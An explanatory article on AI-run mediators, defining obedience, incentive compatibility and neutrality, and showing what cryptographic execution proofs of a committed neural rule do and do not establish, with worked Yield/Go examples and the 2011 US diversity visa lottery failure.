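# Computational integrity proofs and the fairness of a mediator's rule

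## Mediators, announced rules and proofs of execution

A mediator is a party or system that receives reports from several participants and privately recommends an action to each. For example, a navigation service collects drivers' destinations and sends each driver a route, and dispute-resolution software can take confidential claims from two sides and advise each whether to settle. The recommendation rule is the function, possibly randomised, that turns the reports into recommendations. Participants seldom see this function. Instead, they get an announcement, which is the operator's description of how the rule behaves in ordinary language. The operator might announce, for instance, that nobody gains by lying to the mediator and that it treats everyone alike.

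When the mediator is an AI system, the rule may be a neural rule, meaning one that a trained network computes. The operator may keep the network's weights secret and offer cryptographic evidence that the network produced the recommendations. Judging such a mediator takes some game theory, to define exactly what the announcement means, and some cryptography, to determine what the evidence establishes.

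### What a mediator does

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) sets out the standard model. Each participant has private information, called her type, and reports a type to the mediator, truthfully or not. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that depends on all the reports, and tells each participant only her own action. Each participant then decides what to do. SUTD's *Topics in Games, Learning, and Optimization*, a set of lecture notes, describes the mediator as a trusted referee who can suggest actions but cannot force anyone to take them.

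Some mediators have more power than this and can choose moves for the players. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but all would gain if all cooperated. Without intervention, the models defected throughout. The researchers then let players delegate their move to a mediator, which chose it according to who else had delegated. Mediation and contracts for side payments were the most effective of the four remedies tested. However, the players knew the mediator's full plan in advance, so they did not have to trust an announcement.

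Participants can sometimes do without a mediator. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that players can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves if they number more than three times the size of the largest coalition that might cheat, at least when messages arrive in fixed rounds. With fewer players, some outcomes that a mediator makes possible cannot be achieved without one. Guarding against one cheat therefore takes at least four players, so two parties to a dispute cannot in general replace their mediator with conversation.

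Participants therefore have to trust the mediator. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) calls the availability of a trustworthy mediator a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Its example is Goethe, who wanted to find out how much his publisher valued one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much.

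A mediator can also tamper with the process. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, an auctioneer who reads all the bids can add a fake one to raise the price. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* and observe that research on cooperation between AI agents often implicitly assumes a trusted central mediator.

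### The properties an operator may announce

A game in table form (or "normal form") lists the players, the actions available to each player, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. All players choose once, at the same time. For example, two drivers reach a crossing together. In each cell below, driver 1's payoff comes first.

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
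| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

A recommendation is the single action that the mediator sends to one player. A traffic light is a mediator for this game. Half the time it shows "go" to driver 1 and "stop" to driver 2, and half the time it shows the reverse. It needs no reports from the drivers, but it correlates their actions. If each driver tossed a private coin instead, they would crash one time in four.

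Obedience is the condition that a participant who receives a recommendation cannot expect to gain by departing from it. She may use her own recommendation as evidence of what the others have received. *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, applies this test to a traffic light. A driver who sees "stop" knows that the other sees "go", so her best response is to stop. A driver who sees "go" knows that the other is stopping, so she should go.

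A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint recommendations under which obedience holds for every participant. Written out, for every participant i, every action a that the mediator may recommend to her, and every alternative a′:

Σ_b p(a, b) · [u_i(a′, b) − u_i(a, b)] ≤ ε

Here b is a combination of actions recommended to everyone else, and the sum Σ_b runs over all such combinations. The number p(a, b) is the probability that the mediator recommends a to participant i and b to the others, and u_i is her payoff. The square bracket is what she gains by playing a′ when told to play a, while the others obey. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest gain the condition allows, and it is zero in an exact correlated equilibrium. The left-hand side is ½ × (−100 − 0) = −50 for the driver who sees "stop" and ½ × (0 − 1) = −½ for the driver who sees "go". Both values are negative,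 so the traffic light meets the condition even when ε is zero. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent, so a recommendation tells a player nothing about what the others will do.

The tolerance matters in practice because a neural rule usually meets the condition only approximately. Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, trained a network that takes a game's payoff table and returns an approximate equilibrium. They state the condition in the form above, with gains weighted by how often the recommendation occurs. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* instead uses the probabilities given that the recommendation has arrived. The two forms agree when ε is zero but can differ widely when ε is positive. For example, if a participant gains 5 units by disobeying a certain recommendation,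 and the mediator sends it once in a hundred times, the gain is 0.05 in the weighted form but 5 for a participant who has received the recommendation.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. The participant must decide before seeing her recommendation whether to follow it or to play some fixed action a′, so the sum in the formula runs over her recommendations a as well as over b. Suppose a mediator for rock-paper-scissors picks one of the three signs at random and recommends it to both players, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If both obey, they always tie. Committing in advance to any one sign wins, loses and ties equally often, so it also averages 0, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told "rock" knows that her opponent was told the same, so if her opponent obeys, she can win by playing paper. Every correlated equilibrium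 is also a coarse one, but an operator who has established only the coarse property cannot promise people who see their recommendations before acting that obeying is their best choice. Marris and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent when each player has only two actions.

A rule is incentive compatible if no participant gains by misreporting, and strategyproof if this holds whatever the others report. Canetti and colleagues write strategyproofness as u_i(t_i, M(t_i, t_−i)) ≥ u_i(t_i, M(t_i′, t_−i)), on average over any randomness in the rule, where M is the rule, t_i is participant i's true type, t_i′ is any false one, and t_−i is the reports of the others. An offer like Goethe's can satisfy this condition. Suppose the publisher values the poem at 900, the sealed price is 700, and any bid of at least 700 buys the poem at 700. Bidding less than 900 would not lower the price,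 and bidding less than 700 would lose the sale. If the publisher instead had to pay its own bid, an honest bid of 900 would leave it no profit, while a bid of 700 would leave a profit of 200. That 200 is the publisher's regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting.

A participant can lie in her report to a mediator and then ignore the resulting advice. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* calls a rule a communication equilibrium if no participant can gain from any such combination.

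A rule is neutral if swapping the participants' labels swaps their treatment and changes nothing else. The traffic light above is neutral. A light that favours driver 1 nine times in ten is still a correlated equilibrium, though not a neutral one, because whoever sees "stop" still faces a driver who is going. Obedience therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. Marris and colleagues built this symmetry, which they call equivariance under player permutations, into the architecture of their network. They point out that a network can exploit it only if all players have the same number of actions. Where participants have different options, an operator who announces equal treatment must first specify which swaps that covers.

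### Commitments and proofs of computation

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a program or set of weights without revealing it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) define it as the output of an algorithm that takes a message and fresh randomness, and they require it to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that the published value reveals nothing about the message, and binding means that nobody can feasibly open the same value to two different messages. An insurer that has committed to the model an auditor approved cannot later use a different model to answer customers and pass it off as the approved one.

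Canetti and colleagues give a commitment scheme for a single bit that is simple enough to work through by hand. Everyone knows two numbers, g and h, and all multiplication is modulo a large prime. To commit to 0, the sender picks a random exponent ρ and publishes g^ρ; to commit to 1, she publishes h^ρ. g and h are chosen so that both formulas produce every possible value equally often, so an onlooker learns nothing about the bit. To open one value both ways, the sender would need exponents ρ and ρ′ with g^ρ = h^ρ′, and from these she could calculate which power of g equals h. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a feasible way to solve it on an ordinary computer. Small numbers give no protection. For example, modulo 7 with g = 2 and h = 4, the published value 4 is both 2² and 4¹, so the sender can claim either bit. Systems for neural networks use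 other schemes to commit to whole tables of weights at once, but hiding and binding mean the same there.

A proof system lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a public statement is true when the evidence for it is private. Completeness means that an honest prover with valid evidence always succeeds. Soundness means that a cheating prover almost never succeeds with a false statement. Luck and colleagues require a stronger version, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who succeeds must actually possess the evidence. This matters for the bit commitment, where every published value is both a power of g and a power of h. An opening to 0 therefore always exists, so a useful proof must show that the sender knows one.

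These guarantees are conditional. Canetti and colleagues compare them to the lock icon in a web browser, which people take to mean that nobody else can see the page. The icon guarantees this only if certain well-studied problems are as hard as mathematicians believe, the attacker has no more computing power than the scheme allows for, the attacker doesn't make an extremely lucky guess, and the software has no bugs.

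A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Such a proof doesn't reveal the weights, but the outputs still may. Canetti and colleagues warn that an outcome alone can reveal quite a lot about the rule behind it.

Succinct proofs are short, and the work of checking them grows more slowly than the computation they cover, so a participant with a laptop can verify a computation that took the operator a rack of processors. Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it. Sun and colleagues (2023) put the overhead at ten to twenty times the running time for a network the size of GPT-2. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. These figures come from benchmarks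 of the network's main operations at an input length of 512 tokens (word fragments), so they are a guide to scale. The system proves a committed model's score on texts that an auditor picks, but most of the work is the same forward computation that produces an ordinary answer.

Such a proof covers a neural network by breaking the computation into steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists what must hold at each matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a network's running time. The input must be the output of the preceding step, the product must be correct, and the weights must match the published commitment. Linking these checks from the first layer to the last shows that the answer came from the committed network. The network's layout is usually not secret. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*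 (2026), the prover and verifier both know how many layers there are and which units connect to which, and only the weights and intermediate values are hidden by commitments.

An execution proof is a computational integrity proof, that is, cryptographic evidence that an output is the result of running the committed program on the stated input. Its statement reads:

> I know weights w that match commitment c, and y is the output of program f with weights w on input x and random seed r.

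For a mediator, f is the network's public layout and the code around it, x is the list of reports and y is the list of recommendations. The seed r is included because a recommendation rule may be random. Canetti and colleagues treat a randomised rule as a deterministic function of the reports and a string of random bits, so the proof has a definite computation to check. In one of their constructions, the operator and the participants contribute to those bits, and the result is properly random as long as at least one of them draws honestly.

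The mediator cannot simply publish x or y, because a participant who saw the others' recommendations could use them when deciding whether to obey. Canetti and colleagues describe a variant that avoids publishing y, in which the operator proves to each participant only that her own part of the outcome is correct. In their main protocol, participants still report in public, so a mediator that promises confidential reports would have to put x under a commitment as well.

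The same protocol separates two kinds of proof. Before anyone reports, the operator gives a property proof, which shows that the committed rule is incentive compatible or has some other property she wishes to establish. After the reports are in, she gives an execution proof, which shows that the committed rule produces the outcome from those reports. Many operators will have only an execution proof. Its statement contains no payoffs and no comparison with other reports the participants could have made, so it does not establish that the rule is incentive compatible.

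## Reading what the proof says

A participant who has read the announced rule may still wonder whether it decided her own case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) describes someone who faces a tax audit or a search under a partly random scheme and cannot tell whether the rule selected her or an official singled her out on a whim. An execution proof can settle that doubt, within limits that depend on the items in its statement: the program, the weights, the input, the seed and the output.

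### The five items in the statement

The program f consists of the network's layout and the code around it. The proof ties the operator to f, so it matters how much of the mediator f includes. Inference Labs' *Why zk-ML?*, a page of vendor documentation, describes proofs for selected "slices" of a large model, such as its final classification step, while the rest runs without a proof. An operator who proved only the last step of a mediator could change everything before it. The program in the proof can also differ from the one that participants use. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) criticises earlier systems for proving a surrogate instead of the model that the provider serves.

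The commitment c fixes the weights w, but only for proofs that refer to that value of c. Because commitments use fresh randomness, an outsider cannot tell whether two different published values hide the same weights. All participants should therefore receive proofs against a single value of c. The operator should also publish c before she learns who the participants are, since otherwise she can choose weights that suit her favourites. If the network keeps learning from each case, every update needs a new commitment.

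A match with c also doesn't guarantee that the operator ran as much computation as the network's layout suggests. *FlashProve-Next* cites a result called Hollow-LLM, which concerns networks with a public layout and secret weights. An operator can fill a nominally large network with zeros or other simple patterns, and then run far less computation.

The input x is the list of reports that the operator fed to the program, and the proof does not show that the participants sent them. A participant can check her own report if the operator lets her open her part of a commitment to x, but she cannot easily rule out extra entries. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lottery operator could insert entries for nonexistent applicants and, if one of them wins, give the prize to anyone the operator likes. Excluding such entries requires further techniques, which researchers have developed for electronic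 voting.

When the mediator is a language model, its input also includes the operator's standing instructions, or prompt, which participants may never see. *FlashProve-Next* notes that earlier systems do not model hidden prompts. If the proof does not fix the prompt, an operator can add "favour the landlord" to the instructions in one dispute while still using the committed weights.

The proof does not show where the seed r came from, so an operator who dislikes a result may be able to draw another seed and run the program again. Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. Even with a fixed seed, an operator may be able to reorder the cases so that favoured people get favourable random numbers. The remedy is to let the participants contribute to the seed, as in the construction by Canetti and colleagues, and to fix the order of cases before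 anyone knows the seed. A mediator must also keep the seed secret until everyone has acted, because a participant who knows the rule, the reports and the seed can work out what the others were told.

The program computed the output y from x and r, and the proof covers no other input. If ten participants each report one of a hundred possible types, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible lists of reports, and a proof for one session covers one of them. Whether a participant would have gained by reporting something else depends on the outputs for other lists.

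### What the proof rules out

If the operator handles these points properly, the proof prevents some serious abuses. Like the insurer in the earlier example, she cannot pass an audit with one model and then serve another. Kroll and colleagues report this kind of substitution in American voting machines, where officials have often used uncertified updates even though many jurisdictions require certified software. Proofs checked against a commitment to the certified software would have exposed the substitution.

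If the operator sends a participant an altered recommendation, she also cannot produce a valid proof for it without breaking the cryptography. In a later dispute, a court can order her to open the commitments and check that the rule and reports she reveals are the ones she used.

Finally, she cannot use one set of weights for her friends and another for strangers, as long as everyone verifies against the same c. But a single rule can still treat people differently. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax-audit formula that adds weight for a particular postal code, gender and birth month, which could single out individuals. An execution proof would correctly show that the tax authority had applied this formula to everybody.

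### Three rules that pass the same proof

Consider two agents who each choose Yield or Go. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The operator announces that following the mediator's advice is always in an agent's interest and that the mediator treats both agents alike. The agents send no reports, so x is empty. The weights are the probabilities of recommending (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Go) and (Go, Yield). The program reads a seed between 0 and 1, divides that interval into segments whose lengths are the three probabilities, in that order, and picks the outcome whose segment contains the seed.

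Rule A gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3. An agent who is told "Yield" knows that the other agent is equally likely to have been told "Yield" or "Go". Her expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if she obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if she goes instead. An agent who is told "Go" knows that the other is yielding, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Rule A is therefore obedient. It is also neutral, because swapping the agents' labels leaves the probabilities unchanged.

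Rule B uses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An agent who is told "Yield" knows that the other is yielding with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Her expected payoff is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 if she obeys and 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 if she goes, so Rule B is not obedient, although it is neutral.

Rule C recommends (Go, Yield) every time. Agent 1 gets 7 by going and would get 6 by yielding. Agent 2 gets 2 by yielding and would get 0 by going. Both do best by obeying, so the rule is obedient. It is not neutral, because swapping the agents' labels does not swap their recommendations.

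| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three outcomes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Told "Yield": obey / disobey | 4 / 3.5 | 5 / 5.25 | 2 / 0 |
| Told "Go": obey / disobey | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| Average payoffs if both obey | 5, 5 | 5.4, 5.4 | 7, 2 |
| Obedient | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutral | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes the execution proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

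Now suppose the seed is 0.9. The first two outcomes cover the range from 0 to 0.67 under rule A and from 0 to 0.8 under rule B, so the program returns (Go, Yield) under both. Under rule C, it returns (Go, Yield) for any seed. An auditor who sees the seed and both recommendations receives the same statement in all three cases, that the operator knows weights that match c and that (Go, Yield) is the program's output on seed 0.9. Only the value of c may differ, and c reveals nothing about the weights. The proof verifies in all three cases because the statement is true in each.

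Rule B is the most likely to mislead. If both agents obey, each averages 5.4, against 5 under rule A, so an operator could advertise B as the better mediator. But an agent who reasons about her own payoff will go when told to yield. If both do this, both go every time and get nothing.

An operator who secretly wants to favour agent 1 can also use the seed to do so, by committing to rule A and redrawing the seed until the rule gives (Go, Yield). This takes three draws on average. The agents then get the outcomes of rule C, with a valid proof for rule A.

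### A lottery that ran as written

A government lottery failed in much this way in 2011, although it came with no cryptographic proof. The US diversity visa programme offers permanent residence by lottery to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department had guaranteed all applicants within a region an equal chance, whatever day they applied. In May 2011 its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) told entrants that the results were void because they did not represent a "fair, random selection".

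The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) explains what happened. The responsible office had replaced a commercial statistics package that had worked for years with a program written by a contractor. A coding error in the new program made the ranking non-random, and 98 percent of the winners came from the first two days of the thirty-day entry period. If entries had arrived evenly, a random draw would have taken about 7 percent from those two days.

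The available evidence indicates that the program ran as written. In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a suit by some of the original winners, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarised two sworn declarations by the office's former director. He said the program took petitions in the order they were stored on the hard drive. According to him, this explained even the 2 percent of winners who had applied later, because the database had filled gaps between early petitions with later ones. One plaintiff disputed this account, and the court called his argument "little more than guesswork". The Iran Times reported that the State Department had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the computer.

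An execution proof would therefore have verified, because the program did compute the list of winners (y) from the stored petitions (x). The contractor's tests had the same weakness. According to the inspector general, they checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. The faulty program met both conditions, and nobody tested whether the order was random.

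The mistake hurt the people involved. The court put the number of entries at almost 15 million, and about 22,000 winners had already looked up their results when the Department closed the website. Most of those who sued did not win in the second draw.

### Procedural regularity and fairness

Kroll and colleagues use the visa lottery to explain what they call procedural regularity, which means that an authority makes decisions "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They break it down into four guarantees:

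- The authority used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random inputs.

An execution proof supplies most of the evidence for consistent use and reproducibility. For the timing, participants need a commitment with a reliable date. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment in a newspaper or an official journal. For the random inputs, participants need to know how the operator obtained the seed.

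Kroll and colleagues treat fairness separately from procedural regularity, which they say does not guarantee that a rule is good policy. They discuss non-discrimination later in the article and describe the tools available for it as less robust. Those tools need an exact definition of fairness, and they leave that choice to policymakers. They do insist that procedural regularity comes first, because there is little point in proving things about a rule if nobody can establish that it produced the decision. An execution proof is therefore a necessary first step for a mediator with a secret rule.

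Rules A, B and C can all satisfy the four guarantees. Suppose the operator commits to rule C before anyone knows who will be agent 2, so she has not aimed it at a particular person. She applies the rule consistently, and anyone who learns the weights can reproduce its output, but agent 2 still gets 2 while agent 1 gets 7.

The redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose for the visa lottery has the same gap. The State Department would publish commitments to its software and to the applications, obtain a random seed through a public procedure, and prove that the committed software produced the announced winners. A faulty program could pass these checks by accepting the seed and ignoring it, as rule C does. The proposal therefore adds an audit, which would have caught the 2011 error. An oversight body would check that the committed source code implements the policy in the statute.

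### How vendors describe their proofs

Some vendors of execution proofs accurately state what their proofs cover. Inference Labs says its proofs address one question: "Did *this particular* approved model produce *that* answer?" It adds that this is not the same as AI safety in general.

Lagrange's *DeepProve* starts in much the same way, by saying that its software can prove that the system used the expected model and computed the results correctly. Further down, however, the page claims that the product helps to "prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior" and to ensure that AI systems serve human interests. Neither claim follows from what the software can prove. If a model gives deceptive advice, a correct run of that model produces deceptive advice with a valid proof.

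Chainlink's *Understanding Verifiable AI* imagines a bank that gives a loan applicant "cryptographic proof that the decision was made using an approved, unbiased algorithm". The word "approved" is defensible if a regulator has published the commitment of the model it examined, because the applicant can compare the two values. The word "unbiased" needs evidence about how the model treats other applicants, and a proof of one decision contains none. (A notice on the page warns that a language model generated or substantially assisted the text, so it may be a careless sentence more than a considered claim.)

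Readers can quickly test such statements against rules A, B and C, because an execution proof can support a claim only if the claim is true of all three. "The operator used the rule she committed to" passes this test, but "the mediator is fair" and "you can safely follow its advice" do not.

### When publishing the rule is enough

An operator might respond by publishing the rule. Anyone could then inspect it, and the execution proof would show what readers cannot check themselves, that the recommendations came from that rule. This works for a short, legible rule. A reader who knows that the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 can repeat the arithmetic above and find that rule B is not obedient.

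Someone still has to inspect the program. The faulty lottery program's task was simple, and an independent reviewer might well have noticed that it did not shuffle anything. But the inspector general found that the office's independent validation team had no part in planning or introducing the program.

Publication helps much less for a neural rule. Kroll and colleagues observe that the source code of a machine-learning system shows how the system learns, but not the decision rule it has learned from data. Publishing the weights as well technically discloses the rule, but as perhaps a billion numbers, none of which corresponds to a payoff or to a way of treating agent 1. A reader can run the network on cases of her choice, which is valuable, but her evidence then covers only the cases she tried. Kroll and colleagues note that even with ordinary software, experts often struggle to predict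 from the code what a program will do.

Publishing a rule can also defeat its purpose. Tax authorities keep their audit criteria secret because evaders would adapt to them. A mediator's operator may keep its rule secret for a similar reason, or to protect an expensive model. Participants then have to rely on properties that someone has tested or proved for the committed weights.

### What the proof itself rests on

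Even the narrow claim of correct execution depends on several technical conditions. In *zkComposer* (2026), the provider and the client first translate the model's operations into arithmetic constraints, which together form a circuit. The proof establishes that these constraints hold. If the circuit leaves out one that the program needs, a dishonest operator can exploit the gap. For example, many networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the circuit checks only that the result is either zero or the original number, the operator can set any positive number to zero and still produce a valid proof. Someone independent therefore needs to compare the circuit with the program.

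The circuit also works with whole numbers, while networks normally compute with fractions. In the procedure that Inference Labs describes, the provider converts the model to integers before computing the commitment, so the committed rule is a rounded version of the original and may have different properties. For example, a rule for the Yield/Go game with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 is barely obedient, because an agent who is told "Yield" gets about 4.67 on average whether she obeys or not. Truncating the probabilities to one decimal place gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which are then rescaled to add up to one. Obeying "Yield" now gives about 4.86 and disobeying gives 5, so the rounded rule is not obedient. Real systems round far more finely, but the same problem can arise, so anyone who tests a mediator should test the rounded version that the proof covers.

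Systems also differ in how precisely they specify rounding. *Sable* (2026) specifies every rounding step, whereas zkLLM, an earlier system for language models, approximates some of the network's functions.

A third condition applies to proof systems with a trusted setup, in which somebody computes public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy the number. Anyone who keeps it can forge proofs of false statements. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which benchmarks proofs for models of up to 70 billion weights, uses test parameters that the researchers generated locally. That is reasonable in a timing experiment, but an operator who generated her own parameters could forge proofs about her own mediator. Inference Labs says it uses a system without a trusted setup, which avoids the problem.

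### The cost in 2026

Published proving times vary widely with the system, the hardware and the length of the input. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is a common test case because it is small. For a 16-token input on 32 processor threads, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports average proving times of 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about 14 minutes for the smallest version if the prover handles the model's twelve layers one after another.

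Systems that use graphics processors can handle larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights, where proving one inference took 388 seconds and verifying it took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* compares systems by dividing proving time by the number of weights and tokens. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and *Sable* takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on a model with 32 billion weights. If these rates held for an input of 1,000 tokens to a model of that size, zkLLM would need about 16 minutes to prove the inference and *Sable* would need between 15 and 24 seconds.

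Part of this improvement comes from faster hardware. More importantly for a mediator with a secret rule, *Sable* is not zero-knowledge and leaves that to future work. It reports a comparable speed for FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system, of 0.56 picoseconds, counting only the weights that the model uses for each token. At these speeds, a mediator that advises two parties to a dispute could attach a proof to every session, but proofs would take too long for a navigation service that answers drivers within a second.

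Operators can reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* proves a sample of a network's layers, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the prover reveal the values along a path through the network, which takes milliseconds. This weakens the guarantee for a single session. If a verifier checks 8 of 80 layers at random, an operator who falsifies one layer escapes detection nine times in ten.

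## Turning the announcement into statements that can be checked

Suppose the operator of a mediator for two-party disputes makes this announcement:

> We treat both sides alike, and neither side does better by ignoring our advice or misstating its interests.

The sentence makes three claims. "Ignoring our advice" concerns obedience, "misstating its interests" concerns incentive compatibility, and "treat both sides alike" concerns neutrality. Each claim must be written as a formula before anyone can test or prove it, and the English allows several formulas for each. An operator who already has a rule can pick whichever reading the rule satisfies.

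The Yield/Go game can model the dispute, with each side either giving way (Yield) or insisting (Go). The mediator's rule now also depends on what the sides report, so p(a, b | t₁, t₂) is the probability that the mediator recommends a to side 1 and b to side 2 when side 1 reports t₁ and side 2 reports t₂.

### Ignoring the advice

For side 1, a natural first draft covers every pair of reports, every action a that the mediator may recommend and every alternative a′:

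Σ_b p(a, b | t₁, t₂) · [u₁(a′, b) − u₁(a, b)] ≤ ε

The condition for side 2 is the same with the roles exchanged. This is the obedience condition with reports added, but the announcement does not include the words "for every pair of reports". The operator may have meant that obeying is in a side's interest on average over the reports the other side is likely to send, since neither side sees the other's report.

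A rule can pass the average reading and fail the stricter one. Suppose each side reports which of two insurers covers it. Each side is equally likely to have either insurer, independently of the other side, and the insurers don't affect the payoffs. When both sides name the same insurer, the mediator uses rule B's probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Go) and (Go, Yield). When they name different insurers, it uses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A side that knows only its own insurer faces the average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it sees "Yield", it expects about 4.29 from obeying and 4 from going, so it obeys. But if it also learns that both sides have the same insurer, it faces rule B's probabilities, and going has the higher expected payoff.

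The stricter reading is safer when the sides might learn about each other's reports, as they often can in a dispute. It also doesn't require the operator to estimate how likely each report is.

The wording also leaves open whether one side ignores the advice alone or both do so together. Under Rule A, which gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, each side gets 5 on average and neither gains by ignoring the advice alone. But if both agree to ignore the mediator and always yield, each gets 6, so Rule A fails if the announcement covers joint deviations. The phrase "neither side" suggests that it covers only one side at a time, and the pact would be fragile anyway, because each side could gain by breaking it and going. With hundreds of participants, some of whom share an owner or an adviser, an operator should say how large a group the claim covers.

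In this game, it matters less whether a side decides to ignore its advice before or after seeing it. If a side had to decide before, the coarse condition would be the right one. Against rule B, a side that decides in advance to always go averages 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, compared with 5.4 for obeying, so rule B fails under either condition. With three actions, such as accepting, countering and suing, the timing can matter, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. People in a dispute read the advice before they act, so the translation should use the full condition.

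Finally, ε needs a number and a unit. Under rule B, a side that sees "Yield" gains 0.25 by going, or 0.2 if one weights the gain by how often that recommendation arrives. An operator who sets ε at 0.25 can call rule B obedient, and one who sets it at 0.1 cannot. A gain of 0.2 is less than 3 percent of the largest payoff, but it is worth £2,000 if one unit stands for £10,000. The translation should state ε in units that the participants care about and say which form of the gain it limits. The operator should fix ε before anyone tests the rule, since otherwise she can set it just above whatever gain the testers find.

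### Misstating interests

The second claim compares an honest report with a false one. For each side i, every true type t_i, every false report t_i′ and every report t_−i from the other side:

u_i(t_i, M(t_i′, t_−i)) − u_i(t_i, M(t_i, t_−i)) ≤ ε

Here u_i(t_i, M(…)) is the side's expected payoff when both sides follow the recommendations. When ε is zero, this is the strategyproofness condition of Canetti and colleagues. A weaker version averages over the other side's reports. An operator who has established only the weaker version cannot promise anything to a side that has learned its opponent's report.

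The word "or" in the announcement is also a problem, because neither formula covers a side that lies and then disobeys. If the operator means to rule out that combination, she needs the stronger communication-equilibrium condition.

"Interests" is vague as well. If a claimant exaggerates how long her shop was closed, she misstates a fact, but arguably not an interest. The formula covers this lie only if the types include the length of the closure. A translation therefore has to list everything a side can report and every false value it could give.

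### Treating both sides alike

The simplest formula for the third claim says that if the two sides swap reports, they also swap recommendations:

p(a, b | t₁, t₂) = p(b, a | t₂, t₁) for every a, b, t₁ and t₂

"Alike" could also mean other things, such as equal average payoffs, so the operator has to say which she means. If she allows the two sides of this equation to differ slightly, she needs a separate tolerance, because they are probabilities and ε limits a payoff.

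All three formulas hold for a mediator that ignores every report and tosses a fair coin between (Yield, Go) and (Go, Yield). Both sides obey it for the same reason that drivers obey the traffic light, lying has no effect, and swapping the sides changes nothing. Each side averages 4.5, compared with 5 under rule A. The announcement is also true of the coin toss, so the translation is not at fault. Participants who care how good the advice is, or whether a side does better by using the mediator than by staying away, need further statements, because the announcement covers neither.

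### The payoffs in the formulas

The payoffs are the weakest point in the translation. The operator can choose the quantifiers and the tolerance, but the payoffs are facts about other people, and whether obedience holds depends on them.

For a side that sees "Yield" under rule A, obeying is worth 4, as before. If x is its payoff from going while the other side yields, disobeying is worth x/2, because the other side is equally likely to yield or to go. In the table x is 7, but if the true x exceeds 8, the side does better by disobeying. A side for which winning outright is worth 9, perhaps because it wants to deter other claimants, expects 4.5 from going and will ignore the advice. A side also does better by going if it resents giving way so much that yielding while the other side goes is worth less than 1 to it, instead of the assumed 2.

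In both cases, a proof that rule A is obedient for the assumed table remains valid. The statement it proves contains the number 7, and the cryptography cannot check that number against what the participants actually want.

An operator can reduce this dependence by claiming that obedience holds for a range of payoffs. If the rule recommends (Yield, Yield) with probability p and each of the other two outcomes with probability q, a player told to yield does at least as well by obeying as long as p(x − 6) ≤ 2q. If p is above zero, x can be at most 6 + 2q/p.

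| Probabilities of (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Go), (Go, Yield) | Highest x at which a side obeys "Yield" | Average payoff if both obey and x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (rule B) | 6.67 | 5.4 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (rule A) | 8 | 5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 10 | 4.8 |
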